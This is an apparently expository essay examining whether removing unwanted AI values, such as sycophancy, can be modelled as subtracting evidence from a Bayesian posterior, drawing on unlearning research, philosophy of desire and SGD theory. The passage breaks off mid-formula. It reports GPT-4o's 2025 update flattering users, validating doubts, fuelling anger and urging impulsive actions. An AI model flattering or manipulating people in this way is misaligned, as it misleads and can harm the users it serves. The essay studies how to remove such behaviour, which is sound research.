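# Is Subtracting Evidence from a Learned Posterior a Coherent Model of Changing AI Values?

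## Training as evidence and removal as subtraction

Training sometimes gives a large language model a disposition (a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations) that its developer did not want. One way to think about removing it comes from Bayesian statistics, the theory of how a reasoner should revise probabilities as data arrive. If training works like Bayesian updating, then training data are evidence, and an unwanted disposition is a conclusion that some of the evidence supported. Removing that evidence should therefore remove the conclusion. Statisticians can do this exactly for simple models, and computer scientists attempt it for neural networks, for example when a person asks a company to delete their data. It is much less settled whether the idea makes sense for a model's values and goals, as opposed to the facts it has learned.

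Flattery is a convenient case because a developer has already had to deal with it in public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. Besides praising users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

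A rollback works only if the developer kept a copy of the older model, and it discards everything else in the update, which here included work on memory and fresher data. The older version also had some tendency to flatter. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised new training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. Suppose the developer wants a more exact change, one that yields the model training would have produced if nothing in it had encouraged flattery, with everything else intact. The subtraction model is a proposal about what that request means.

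### How a model picks up a disposition

Training has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus of books, articles, code and web forums. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such text well requires modelling the goals and personality traits of the people in it, some of whom are flatterers.

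Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with good responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces its own responses to a prompt, each response receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make responses with higher rewards more probable. Many developers also run a preference stage, which uses pairs of responses where one is marked as better.

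Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy in the models they tested was present before preference training, the stage most researchers had blamed. They ran three benchmarks on each of three fairly small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) whose developers had published a checkpoint from every training stage. In all nine comparisons, the model after supervised fine-tuning already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. Yang and colleagues did not retrain any model without the suspect data, so their results show when sycophancy appears but not which examples caused it. Still, a developer who looks for the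 data behind sycophancy only in the preference stage will probably miss most of it.

### Bayes' rule and log-odds

Three terms carry the Bayesian side of the picture. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the data, and Bayes' rule computes it from the other two:

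$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(D)}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the data, and $p(D)$ is a constant that makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses sum to one. Comparing two hypotheses gets rid of the constant. The odds of $h$ against a rival $h'$ are the ratio of their probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the examples $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are independent of one another given each hypothesis, then

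$$\log\frac{p(h \mid D)}{p(h' \mid D)} = \log\frac{p(h)}{p(h')} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(d_i \mid h)}{p(d_i \mid h')}$$

Each example contributes one term to the sum, positive if $h$ predicted it better and negative if $h'$ did.

Let $h$ be "this assistant flatters" and $h'$ be "this assistant is candid", and suppose the probability of $h$ starts at 20%. Those are odds of 1 to 4, or −2 in base-2 logarithms. Ten examples show the assistant praising weak work, each twice as probable under $h$ as under $h'$, so each adds 1. Five examples show it correcting a user, each half as probable under $h$, so each subtracts 1. The total is −2 + 10 − 5 = 3, which means odds of 8 to 1 and a probability of about 89% that the assistant flatters. Removing the ten examples of praise subtracts 10 and leaves −7, or odds of 1 to 128. Subtraction is appealing because a reasoner who had only ever seen the five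 corrections would also be at −7.

Adding ten more corrections would also bring the total from 3 to −7, so with only these two hypotheses, adding contrary evidence is indistinguishable from deleting the praise. The two changes can be distinguished by including a third hypothesis, that the assistant flatters people about their own work and corrects them about everything else. This hypothesis could fit a record containing both the praise and the extra corrections very well, but it would gain no support from deleted praise.

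OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o episode was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have tipped the model into sycophancy together. The effects of these changes could still have added up in log-odds. If the base-2 log-odds of flattery start at −4, a 6% probability, and each of three changes adds 2, any one change alone raises the probability to 20%, which a tester might miss. All three together raise it to 80%.

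### The model in three steps

The subtraction model makes three claims:

1. Training data are evidence. Each example raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it, at the expense of those that did not.
2. The trained model encodes a posterior. Its behaviour reflects the probabilities that the prior and all the evidence have left in place.
3. Removing a disposition means taking out the evidence that produced it, so as to reach the posterior without that evidence.

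No author seems to have defended all three steps for values. The model combines claims from separate literatures, and people who accept one step often have no reason to defend the others.

The first step has the widest support, though in a loose form. *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper, argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the distribution of training data, which shapes the structures inside the model and through them its behaviour on new inputs. Its background theory is Bayesian, and it draws on the result that Bayesian inference can sometimes favour a simpler, less accurate model over an accurate but more complex one, which is a reason for caution about simply adding and subtracting evidence. The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* matches steps one and two more closely. It treats the later stages of training as updating a distribution over characters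 the assistant might be, with training episodes as the evidence.

The best quantitative results for step two come from a related problem. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) applied the log-odds equation to a language model's "belief" in a persona, such as a narcissistic or a psychopathic one. They put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers into the prompt and treated them as likelihood terms. They also added vectors to the model's internal activations, which is called steering, and treated this as a change to the prior. Their equation predicted the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. But prompts and steering don't change the weights, so this shows Bayesian behaviour in a trained model, not in its training. The fit also needed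 a correction because evidence accumulated more slowly than the number of examples, so later examples counted for less than earlier ones. Removing ten examples from a hundred would then subtract less evidence than ten examples contribute on their own.

Step three comes from research on machine unlearning. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, set as their target the exact posterior from retraining on the remaining data, and looked for an approximation as close to it as possible. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, carried the idea over to language models. For a prompt $q$ and a possible answer $y$, they define the contribution of the forget set, the examples whose influence is to go, as

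$$\Delta(y,q) = \log p_D(y \mid q) - \log p_R(y \mid q)$$

where $p_D$ is the deployed model and $p_R$ is a model trained only on the data to keep. Subtract $\Delta$ from the deployed model's log-probabilities and $p_R$ comes back. The difficulty is that nobody has $p_R$ without retraining, so Cong and colleagues estimate the difference with two small assistant models. One learns what to take away, and the other learns the nearby knowledge to put back. On a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the result came closer to a retrained model than two rival methods did, though some of the error bars overlap. All their tests concern facts and texts. And the equation holds by definition for any two models that give every answer some probability, whether or not either of them is Bayesian. The method can therefore succeed without lending any support to step two.

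The researchers also use the word "posterior" differently. Nguyen and colleagues use it for a distribution over the model's parameters, Cong and colleagues for a distribution over answers to a prompt, and Bigelow and colleagues for a degree of belief in a persona. A method for subtracting from one of these does not necessarily work for the others.

### What separates a value from a factual belief

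A value is a disposition that guides choice, not only prediction, by favouring some outcomes over others. Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* does. Beliefs, suspicions and expectations have to fit the world, whereas the world has to fit desires, wishes and hopes. In Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match what the detective wrote, the detective's record is wrong, but a mismatch with the shopping list doesn't make the list wrong.

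This complicates the idea of evidence for a value. A measurement can show that a belief is false, but it is hard to say what could show that a preference is false. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) lists whether desire is answerable to evidence and truth among the questions a theory of desire has to address. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory explains desires in terms of dispositions to act. That theory can be applied to language models without assuming that they feel anything, but it leaves open whether evidence can support such a disposition.

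Flattery could come from a model's factual beliefs or from its values. A model might give up a correct answer under pushback because it puts too high a probability on the user being right. It might have learned, accurately, that praise pleases people. Or it might favour the outcome in which the user is pleased. The first two are factual beliefs, and only the last is a value. A developer would want to correct the mistaken belief and remove the value, but keep the accurate knowledge about praise, which a model needs to write a convincing courtier.

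### Four tests of coherence

The subtraction is well defined in the worked example, where the ten terms to remove are known. It may not be for a real network that flatters users, because the developer has no list of the training examples responsible, and those examples may not look like flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn sycophantic agreement from neutral preference data when the model that supplied the data has the trait. Part of the cause may also be something other than data. OpenAI believed that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and deleting thumbs-up ratings would not by itself restore that signal's weight.

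An exact posterior depends only on which data went in, because adding the same evidence in a different order gives the same sum. Training a network changes its weights in many small steps, each starting where the last one stopped, so the final weights may also depend on the order of the data. SmolLM3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues traced, gave up correct answers under pushback 65.9% of the time after pretraining. The rate fell to 24.5% after an intermediate stage on selected data, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 53.4%. Only a reordered training run could show whether the same fine-tuning data would have had the same effect before the intermediate stage.

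The usual standard for removal is retrain equivalence, which means the model should behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) stress that meeting this standard may change little, because a retrained model can learn the same pattern from similar examples that remain and still get the forgotten examples right. They call this untraining, and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. A developer who untrains the thumbs-up data may well end up with a model that still flatters users.

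Training against a trait can also overshoot the result of removing the evidence for it. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, told models to be sycophantic, collected their answers to 400 prompts, and then trained the models to make those answers less probable when the instruction was absent. This removed none of the original training examples, so in Bayesian terms it added contrary evidence. Agreement with the user's stated opinion fell by an average of 41 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but by only 13 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On two of the three topics, Llama ended within about four points of the 50% expected from random guessing. Yet the purely pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested on questions from the same collection sided with the user about 72% of the time. The comparison is rough because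 the models and scoring differ, but it suggests that a model near chance differs from one whose later training simply left out the flattery. A developer therefore has to decide which of the two to aim for.

The thing being changed may not be a posterior. Marks and colleagues describe the view that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a predictive model on new evidence, which is steps one and two in their strictest form, and judge it "somewhat too strong" for the empirical results. For values, this may depend on what a learned value is. If it is a belief about the assistant's character, as the persona selection model would suggest, there is at least a probability to revise. In shard theory, it is a computation that reinforcement has strengthened and that certain contexts activate, so it is unclear what the likelihoods would refer to.

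## Dividing a likelihood out of an exact posterior

In the flattery example, deletion took one subtraction because there were only two hypotheses and every example had a known weight. The same operation works for a continuous range of hypotheses. Exact posteriors are useful for studying it because any problems that appear can't be due to approximation.

Let $\theta$ be the unknown quantity, such as the share of weak drafts that an assistant praises. Split the data $D$ into $D_e$, the evidence to erase, and $D_r$, the evidence to retain. A reasoner who saw $D_r$ first and $D_e$ afterwards would have made this second update:

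$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D_e \mid \theta, D_r)\,p(\theta \mid D_r)}{p(D_e \mid D_r)}$$

Deletion solves the equation for $p(\theta \mid D_r)$, the posterior before that update. If the erased and retained data are independent of each other given $\theta$, as Nguyen and colleagues assume, the result is

$$p(\theta \mid D_r) \propto \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(D_e \mid \theta)}$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". The right-hand side contains no retained data. A reasoner who has the full posterior and the erased examples can therefore delete without going back to everything else.

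The independence assumption matters when examples resemble one another. Suppose a log contains the same conversation twice because of a copying error, and the reasoner knows this. Given the first copy, the second was certain to appear, so its likelihood is 1 for every $\theta$ and erasing it should change nothing. Dividing by the probability of the conversation would remove the evidence from the first copy, which should stay. The general formula avoids this mistake by dividing by $p(D_e \mid \theta, D_r)$, but using it requires knowing how the erased data depend on the rest.

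In the log-odds of any two values of $\theta$, this division is the same subtraction as in the flattery example. In conjugate models, where the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, the division is also a subtraction in the posterior's parameters. For example, if observations are normally distributed with a known variance $\sigma^2$ and their unknown mean has a normal prior, each observation $y$ adds $1/\sigma^2$ to the posterior's precision (one divided by its variance) and $y/\sigma^2$ to the product of its precision and mean. Deleting the observation subtracts the same two amounts.

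### A Beta example and its limits

The Beta distribution is the conjugate family for yes-or-no data. Beta($a$, $b$) has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and both parameters must be greater than zero. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so as a prior it treats every rate of praise $\theta$ as equally plausible. The assistant then praises eight of ten weak drafts and criticises the other two. The likelihood is $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$ and the posterior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75.

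Dividing by $\theta^3$ deletes three of the successes and leaves $\theta^5(1-\theta)^2$, which is Beta(6, 3), with a mean of about 0.67. A reasoner who had seen only five successes and two failures would hold exactly this posterior.

Deleting nine successes, one more than the assistant produced, leaves $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^2$. This would be Beta(0, 3), which is not a valid probability distribution because the curve rises so steeply near $\theta = 0$ that the area under it is infinite, and no constant can scale that area to one.

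Here the arithmetic shows the mistake, but it won't always. With a prior of Beta(5, 5), the same ten drafts give Beta(13, 7), and deleting nine successes gives Beta(4, 7). That is a valid distribution with a mean of 0.36, even though it corresponds to a record of minus one successes and two failures. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (Rawat, Requeima and colleagues, 2022) describes both outcomes. In its example, a linear regression on five points, deleting all five restored the prior. Deleting a point that had never been in the data gave a valid but meaningless distribution, and deleting points further out gave no valid distribution.

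A deletion can therefore go wrong because the evidence was never there, even if the result normalises. It can also go wrong because the reasoner misjudges what the evidence contributed. Suppose three of the eight successes came from one user who now wants their data removed, but the developer's records show only two. The deletion yields Beta(7, 3) when it should yield Beta(6, 3). The developer couldn't use Beta(9, 3) to correct the records, because the posterior depends on how many successes there were, not on whose drafts they were.

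### Deletion as the inverse of updating

*Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone, 2026) derives the same formula differently. It starts from a 1988 proposal by Arnold Zellner, who treated updating as a process whose inputs are the prior and the likelihood and whose outputs are the posterior and the overall probability of the data. Bayes' rule is the only way of turning these inputs into these outputs for which the information going in equals the information coming out.

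Montcho and colleagues run these accounts backwards. The inputs are now the full posterior and the probability of the full data, minus the contribution of the erased part. For any candidate replacement $q$, they define the information loss as

$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\theta) + \log p(D_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\theta \mid D) + \log p(D) - \log p(D_e \mid \theta, D_r)\big]$$

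where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over $q$. They then prove that this quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and the divided posterior. That divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The posterior on the retained data is therefore the unique minimiser, and its loss is exactly zero.

The theorem is a weaker defence of deletion than it may seem. Putting a minus sign in front of the erased likelihood already assumes that deletion should exactly reverse updating, and anyone who doubted that assumption would object to the sign. The theorem is more useful for judging approximate methods. Because the loss is defined for every candidate, a method that can only search a limited family of distributions still has a definite target and a measure of how far it has missed.

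### Losses in place of likelihoods

Their other result covers data that don't come with a likelihood. It builds on the generalised Bayesian updating of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), which replaces the likelihood with a loss $\ell(\theta)$, a number for how badly each value of $\theta$ does on the data. The updated belief is

$$p(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)\,e^{-w\,\ell(\theta)}$$

where $p_0$ is the prior and the learning rate $w$ sets how strongly the loss counts. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $w$ is 1.

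To find the matching rule for deletion, Montcho and colleagues look for a belief that sheds the unwanted loss while staying close to the current belief. They leave open at first how to measure closeness. Then they impose sequential coherence, the requirement that removing two losses one after the other must give the same result as removing their sum in one go. A company that handles one deletion request on Monday and another on Tuesday should end up where it would have been after a single batch. Within a broad class of measures, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence (up to a scaling factor) meets this requirement, and it leads to the rule

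$$q(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\,e^{v\,\ell(\theta)}$$

Sequential coherence doesn't determine the deletion rate $v$. Suppose flattery and candour start at even odds, and a batch of ratings gives candour a loss 2 points higher than flattery's. With $w = 1$, the odds of flattery rise to $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. Deleting the ratings at $v = 1$ restores even odds. Deleting them at $v = 0.5$ leaves odds of about 2.7 to 1 however the ratings are batched, so this rule is coherent but doesn't fully remove their effect. Montcho and colleagues therefore add inverse consistency, which requires that deleting a loss restore the belief held before that loss was added. This forces $v$ to equal $w$, so deletion gives exactly the generalised posterior on the retained losses.

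The extension matters because many training signals, such as a thumbs-up or a reward, are evaluations of a reply rather than observations that a hypothesis could have predicted. It is unclear what probability the hypothesis "this assistant should flatter" gives to a reward of 0.8. A loss requires no such probability. If a model's state were a prior multiplied by exponentiated losses, a developer who knew the losses could remove them exactly.

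None of this shows that the signals are evidence. Suppose the loss of each hypothesis is the number of letters in its name. "Candid" has six letters and "flattering" has ten, so with $w = 1$ the update favours candour by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Deleting the loss reverses the update exactly, in one batch or several, and so satisfies both requirements, but the number of letters is no reason to believe anything about the assistant. A likelihood, unlike an arbitrary loss, can be a reason because each hypothesis fixes in advance how probable an observation is, and the observation can then turn out to be one that the hypothesis made improbable.

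The learning rate $w$ shows the same gap. It is 1 for a correct likelihood, because probabilities already have a scale, but the developer has to choose it for a loss. Doubling $w$ doubles the weight of the same ratings, so the effect of deleting them depends on the developer's choice.

Montcho and colleagues also prove a parallel theorem for possibility functions, whose largest value must be 1 but whose values need not add up to 1. Reversibility seems to come from how these systems accumulate and rescale factors, whether or not the result is a probability. This partly helps the subtraction model, because its third step, removal by subtraction, could be well defined for a value that training had built up from known losses, even if the first step were false and the training signals had never been evidence for anything.

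### What certainty destroys

Division also fails when the erased evidence ruled out a hypothesis that the retained evidence allows. Suppose a reasoner gives 50% to the hypothesis that the assistant never praises weak work, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates of praise. One instance of such praise rules out the first hypothesis and leaves Beta(2, 1). If the instance turns out to be a forgery, the reasoner should return to the original fifty-fifty split, but dividing by $\theta$ gives 100% to the even spread, Beta(1, 1). For the refuted hypothesis, the formula divides zero by zero, so its original 50% can't be recovered from the posterior.

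The same loss occurs in strict conditioning, the standard rule for learning that a statement is true. The rule sets the probability of every incompatible possibility to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. Here are two reasoners with different priors, who are both told that the assistant is talking to a novice:

| | Novice, flatters | Novice, candid | Expert, flatters | Expert, candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
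| First prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Either posterior | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If the user was an expert, the first reasoner should now expect flattery with 50% probability, and the second with about 92%. Their posteriors are identical, so no rule that uses only the posterior can give both of them the right answer. Belief revision theorists face a similar difficulty with contraction, which is giving up a belief without adopting its negation.

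In *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms treats this as a problem of memory. A reasoner who wants to "deconditionalize", in his term, must have kept the missing information somewhere. One way is to store the earlier probabilities at every update, which gives perfect recall but takes more storage each time. OpenAI relied on this kind of memory when it went back to an earlier copy of GPT-4o.

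Another way to undo an update is to keep a diary of the original prior and everything learned since. The reasoner computes current probabilities from the diary when needed and corrects an error by striking out the mistaken entry. For a trained model, this amounts to keeping the dataset and retraining without the forget set.

Skyrms points out that a diary can sometimes be very short. For coin flips, the number of trials and the number of heads carry all the information that the full sequence has about the coin's bias. The Beta example worked because those counts can be recovered from Beta(9, 3) and the prior. But under certain regularity conditions, a summary of fixed size exists only when the observations come from an exponential family, a class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions. Outside that class, the diary generally has to grow with the data.

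The remaining option is never to become quite certain. A reasoner who learns something keeps a tiny probability for its negation and divides it among the alternatives in their old proportions. If these probabilities are ordinary numbers, Skyrms considers this an easy but short-term form of memory, because they soon become too small to be useful and are hard to distinguish from those of possibilities that really are improbable. Infinitely small numbers would solve both problems in theory, but he regards their practical prospects as a joke.

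### Jeffrey conditioning

Leaving some probability on the alternatives makes more sense when the evidence is uncertain. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives the example of a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. The listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and initially thinks the two about equally likely. After hearing the voice, the listener is about 90% sure that it is Gielgud, but cannot state exactly what in the sound justified the change. Strict conditioning cannot be applied here, because no statement has become certain.

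Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities as given and passes their effect on to everything else. If $p$ is the old distribution, $q$ the new one, and $E_1, \dots, E_n$ the possibilities whose probabilities the experience has changed, then

$$q(H) = \sum_{i} q(E_i)\,p(H \mid E_i)$$

The rule is correct when the conditional probabilities stay fixed, so that $q(H \mid E_i) = p(H \mid E_i)$ for every $i$. Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, and suppose the listener gives $H$ a probability of 80% if the reader is Olivier and 10% if he is Gielgud. Hearing the record lowers the probability of $H$ from 45% to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%.

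Rigidity is symmetric between old and new probabilities, so the rule also works in reverse as long as every $E_i$ keeps some probability. The new distribution still contains the 80% and the 10%, so resetting the weights to fifty-fifty returns $H$ to 45%. If the listener had become certain of Gielgud, the 80% would have been lost. Even without that loss, the listener can't reverse the update from the posterior alone and must also remember either the old weights or how far the voice shifted them.

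These two memories lead to different results once other evidence has come in. Suppose the listener finds the record sleeve after hearing the voice, and it favours Olivier by 3:1. The odds on Gielgud fall from 9:1 to 3:1. The listener then learns that the voice was an imitation and wants to remove its effect on the odds. Returning to the old fifty-fifty weights would discard the evidence from the sleeve as well. Dividing the current odds by 9, the factor by which the voice had shifted them, leaves odds of 3:1 on Olivier, which is what the sleeve alone supports.

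The reason, which Rudolf Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey in correspondence in the late 1950s, is that a new probability such as 90% reflects all the evidence so far, including whatever went into the old one. According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Hartry Field showed in 1978 how to isolate what new evidence contributes by itself. Field's measure uses Bayes factors, the ratios of new odds to old odds. Updates that apply fixed Bayes factors give the same result in any order, whereas Jeffrey updates that fix the new probabilities can give different results when the order changes.

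Ratios of probabilities are not a substitute for ratios of odds. Doubling a probability above a half would give more than 1, so a doubling observed in one case may not be possible in another. Jeffrey tried to use ratios of probabilities, and in Wagner's corrected version of the calculation, reversing the order of two updates produces an intermediate table of probabilities that sum to 441/437, which is more than 1. A developer who recorded only that some training data had raised flattery from 20% to 80% would have the information needed for deletion, provided they read it as a sixteenfold rise in the odds and not as a rise of 60 points or a factor of four.

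### Retracting evidence in expert systems

Designers of medical expert systems had a practical use for deletion decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes a 20-variable network for diagnosing congenital heart disease in newborns. It was built with a London children's hospital that took the first details of each case by telephone. The system starts with a 22% probability for one of six conditions, a malformation called PAIVS. When a caller reports signs of an enlarged left ventricle on the baby's electrocardiogram, the probability rises to 64%.

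That report multiplies the odds by about 6.3. If the report later turns out to concern another baby, dividing the odds by the same number returns the probability of the diagnosis to 22%. The system allows for a 5% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate in reports like this, so a report alone can't reduce the probability of any of the six conditions to zero. If the designers had treated reports as infallible, retraction could have run into the problem of the refuted hypothesis.

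Robert Cowell and Philip Dawid developed fast retraction in 1992, a method meant to compute what a system would conclude if a given finding were removed, without repeating the whole calculation. Jensen (1995), in *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks*, explains why it sometimes failed. The standard software of the time stored probabilities in tables and multiplied each new finding into them. If a finding put a zero in a table, dividing later could not restore the original entry.

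Jensen's remedy leaves the original tables unchanged and stores each finding separately, as a message to multiply in when needed. The program leaves out a message to retract a finding, or swaps it for another to answer a "what if" question. By Jensen's estimate, this very seldom takes more than twice as long as the standard method and never needs more than twice the storage. Doctors can also see which findings a diagnosis depends on by checking how far its probability falls when each finding is left out. In Skyrms's terms, the stored messages are a diary. The method works because each finding is labeled and stored separately. Gradient descent does not store training examples this way in a neural network's weights.

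### Reweighting in cross-validation

Statisticians also delete data to test their models. In leave-one-out cross-validation, they predict each observation from a posterior based on all the others. Refitting the model for every observation would be slow, so a common shortcut is to draw many values of $\theta$ from the full posterior once and weight each draw by $1/p(y_i \mid \theta)$, where $y_i$ is the observation to leave out. The weighted draws approximate the posterior without $y_i$. Montcho and colleagues note that this weighting is an application of the deletion formula.

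The formula is exact, but the weights it gives to posterior draws can be very uneven. Suppose we have 1,000 draws from the Beta(9, 3) posterior in the example of the ten drafts. Deleting one success gives each draw a weight of $1/\theta$, and the weighted sample is equivalent to about 960 equally weighted draws. That number falls to about 530 after three deletions and about 135 after four. With five deletions, the variance of the weights is infinite. A rare draw close to zero can then outweigh all the others combined, and a new set of draws may give a very different answer, even though the exact posterior is still an ordinary distribution, Beta(4, 3).

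This instability arises because few draws fall in the region that the deletion makes important. Rawat and colleagues warn of a related problem. When the likelihood of the erased data falls off quickly away from its peak, dividing by very small numbers can destabilise any algorithm that computes the new posterior. Both problems get worse as the erased data become more influential. Leaving out one observation among thousands usually moves the posterior very little, but a developer who wants to remove a strong disposition would have to delete evidence that moved the posterior a long way.

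## Subtraction from a trained neural network

Every deletion so far has started from a distribution over $\theta$, but training a neural network normally produces a single value. For a model with eight billion parameters, that value is a list of eight billion numbers, which doesn't show how much worse a slightly different list would have fitted the data. Dividing out a likelihood changes the relative probabilities of different values, so it has no effect when there is only one. In the reweighting method from cross-validation, if the sample has only one draw, that draw has all the weight both before and after the deletion.

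To subtract evidence from a network, researchers therefore have to supply the missing distribution. Some argue that training already draws the weights from something like a posterior. Others construct an approximate posterior and subtract the evidence from it.

### How close gradient descent comes to posterior sampling

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a random batch of examples, works out which small change to the weights would most reduce the error on that batch, and makes it. Because each batch is different, the weights keep jittering even late in training. Under some assumptions, this jitter amounts to drawing samples from a posterior. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the noise in these updates must be Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every point, and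 that the loss must not be flat in any direction around its minimum. Real networks violate these assumptions, because their noise varies with direction and position and their weights can move in many directions without affecting the loss. SGD can get stuck along one of these flat directions where a Bayesian learner would not.

Even under favourable assumptions, SGD samples from a tempered posterior, in which the probabilities are raised to a power set by a temperature. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), this temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. Temperature 1 gives the ordinary posterior. At temperature 2, an example that is four times as probable under flattery as under candour only doubles the odds of flattery, so dividing the odds by four would remove twice as much evidence, in log-odds, as training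 added. Here too, deletion has to match the temperature used in training, and developers often change the learning rate and batch size between stages.

The experiments are more encouraging than the assumptions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared functions instead of weights, since many settings of the weights compute the same function. For a range of architectures and datasets, it estimated how often SGD finds a particular function that fits the training data, and how probable that function is under the Bayesian posterior. The posterior was the main determinant of what SGD found, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size and optimiser.

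In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to explain such differences by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which SGD reaches some good regions much more easily than others. To test this, they trained many copies of a small network on a toy dataset and grouped the solutions into clusters. One cluster was more probable under SGD than under the posterior. After a correction for accessibility, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But they chose the correction's free length scale by checking the fit, so some of the agreement is due to tuning. Their theory also doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are usually used to train language models.

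In other solvable cases, the distribution SGD reaches can be far from a Bayesian posterior. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) analyses a case where SGD ends up on a one-dimensional line within a high-dimensional space. A posterior gives some density to every point, so the divergence between the two distributions is infinite. Corlouer and colleagues found that in deep linear networks the final distribution collapses to a single point if the training labels contain no noise, and has roughly the Bayesian form if the labels are noisy. For larger systems such as transformers, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the relation between Bayesian learning theory and the stages of SGD training as conjectural.

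The posterior therefore seems to be a fair guide to the kind of function that training finds, at least in small networks. This partly supports the claim that a trained model encodes a posterior, but it is not enough for deleting evidence, because even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior, each run would produce only one draw.

### Variational unlearning

Nguyen and colleagues instead start from an explicit distribution over the parameters. They use variational inference, which picks a manageable family of distributions, such as the normal distributions, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. For deletion, they score each candidate $q$ by what they call the evidence upper bound:

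$$\mathcal{U}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D_e \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\big]$$

The first term is low when $q$ gives high probability to parameters that make the erased data improbable. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current posterior, so it penalises forgetting everything else. Nguyen and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{U}(q)$ equals a constant plus the divergence between $q$ and the posterior on the retained data. Minimising $\mathcal{U}(q)$ therefore has the same goal as retraining on those data.

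In the fifteen-conversation example, where the odds of flattery were 8 to 1, the first term alone would be lowest if the model were completely certain that the assistant is candid, because each of the ten erased examples is less probable if the assistant is candid. The second term pulls the odds back towards 8 to 1. The sum of the two terms is lowest at 1 to 128, the odds supported by the five remaining corrections. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method for language models, reverses the usual training step to make the forget set less and less probable. It has only the first term, so it has no built-in stopping point.

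The guarantee assumes the exact posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$, which nobody has for a neural network. The substitute is an approximation $q(\theta \mid D)$, and it is least reliable where it is small. Variational inference tends to make distributions too narrow, and its optimisation rarely draws samples from the tails. Unfortunately, deletion often moves probability into those tails. The first remedy is an adjusted likelihood, which switches deletion off wherever the approximate posterior falls below a fraction $\lambda$ of its peak:

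$$p_{\text{adj}}(D_e \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} p(D_e \mid \theta) & \text{if } q(\theta \mid D) > \lambda \max_{\theta'} q(\theta' \mid D) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

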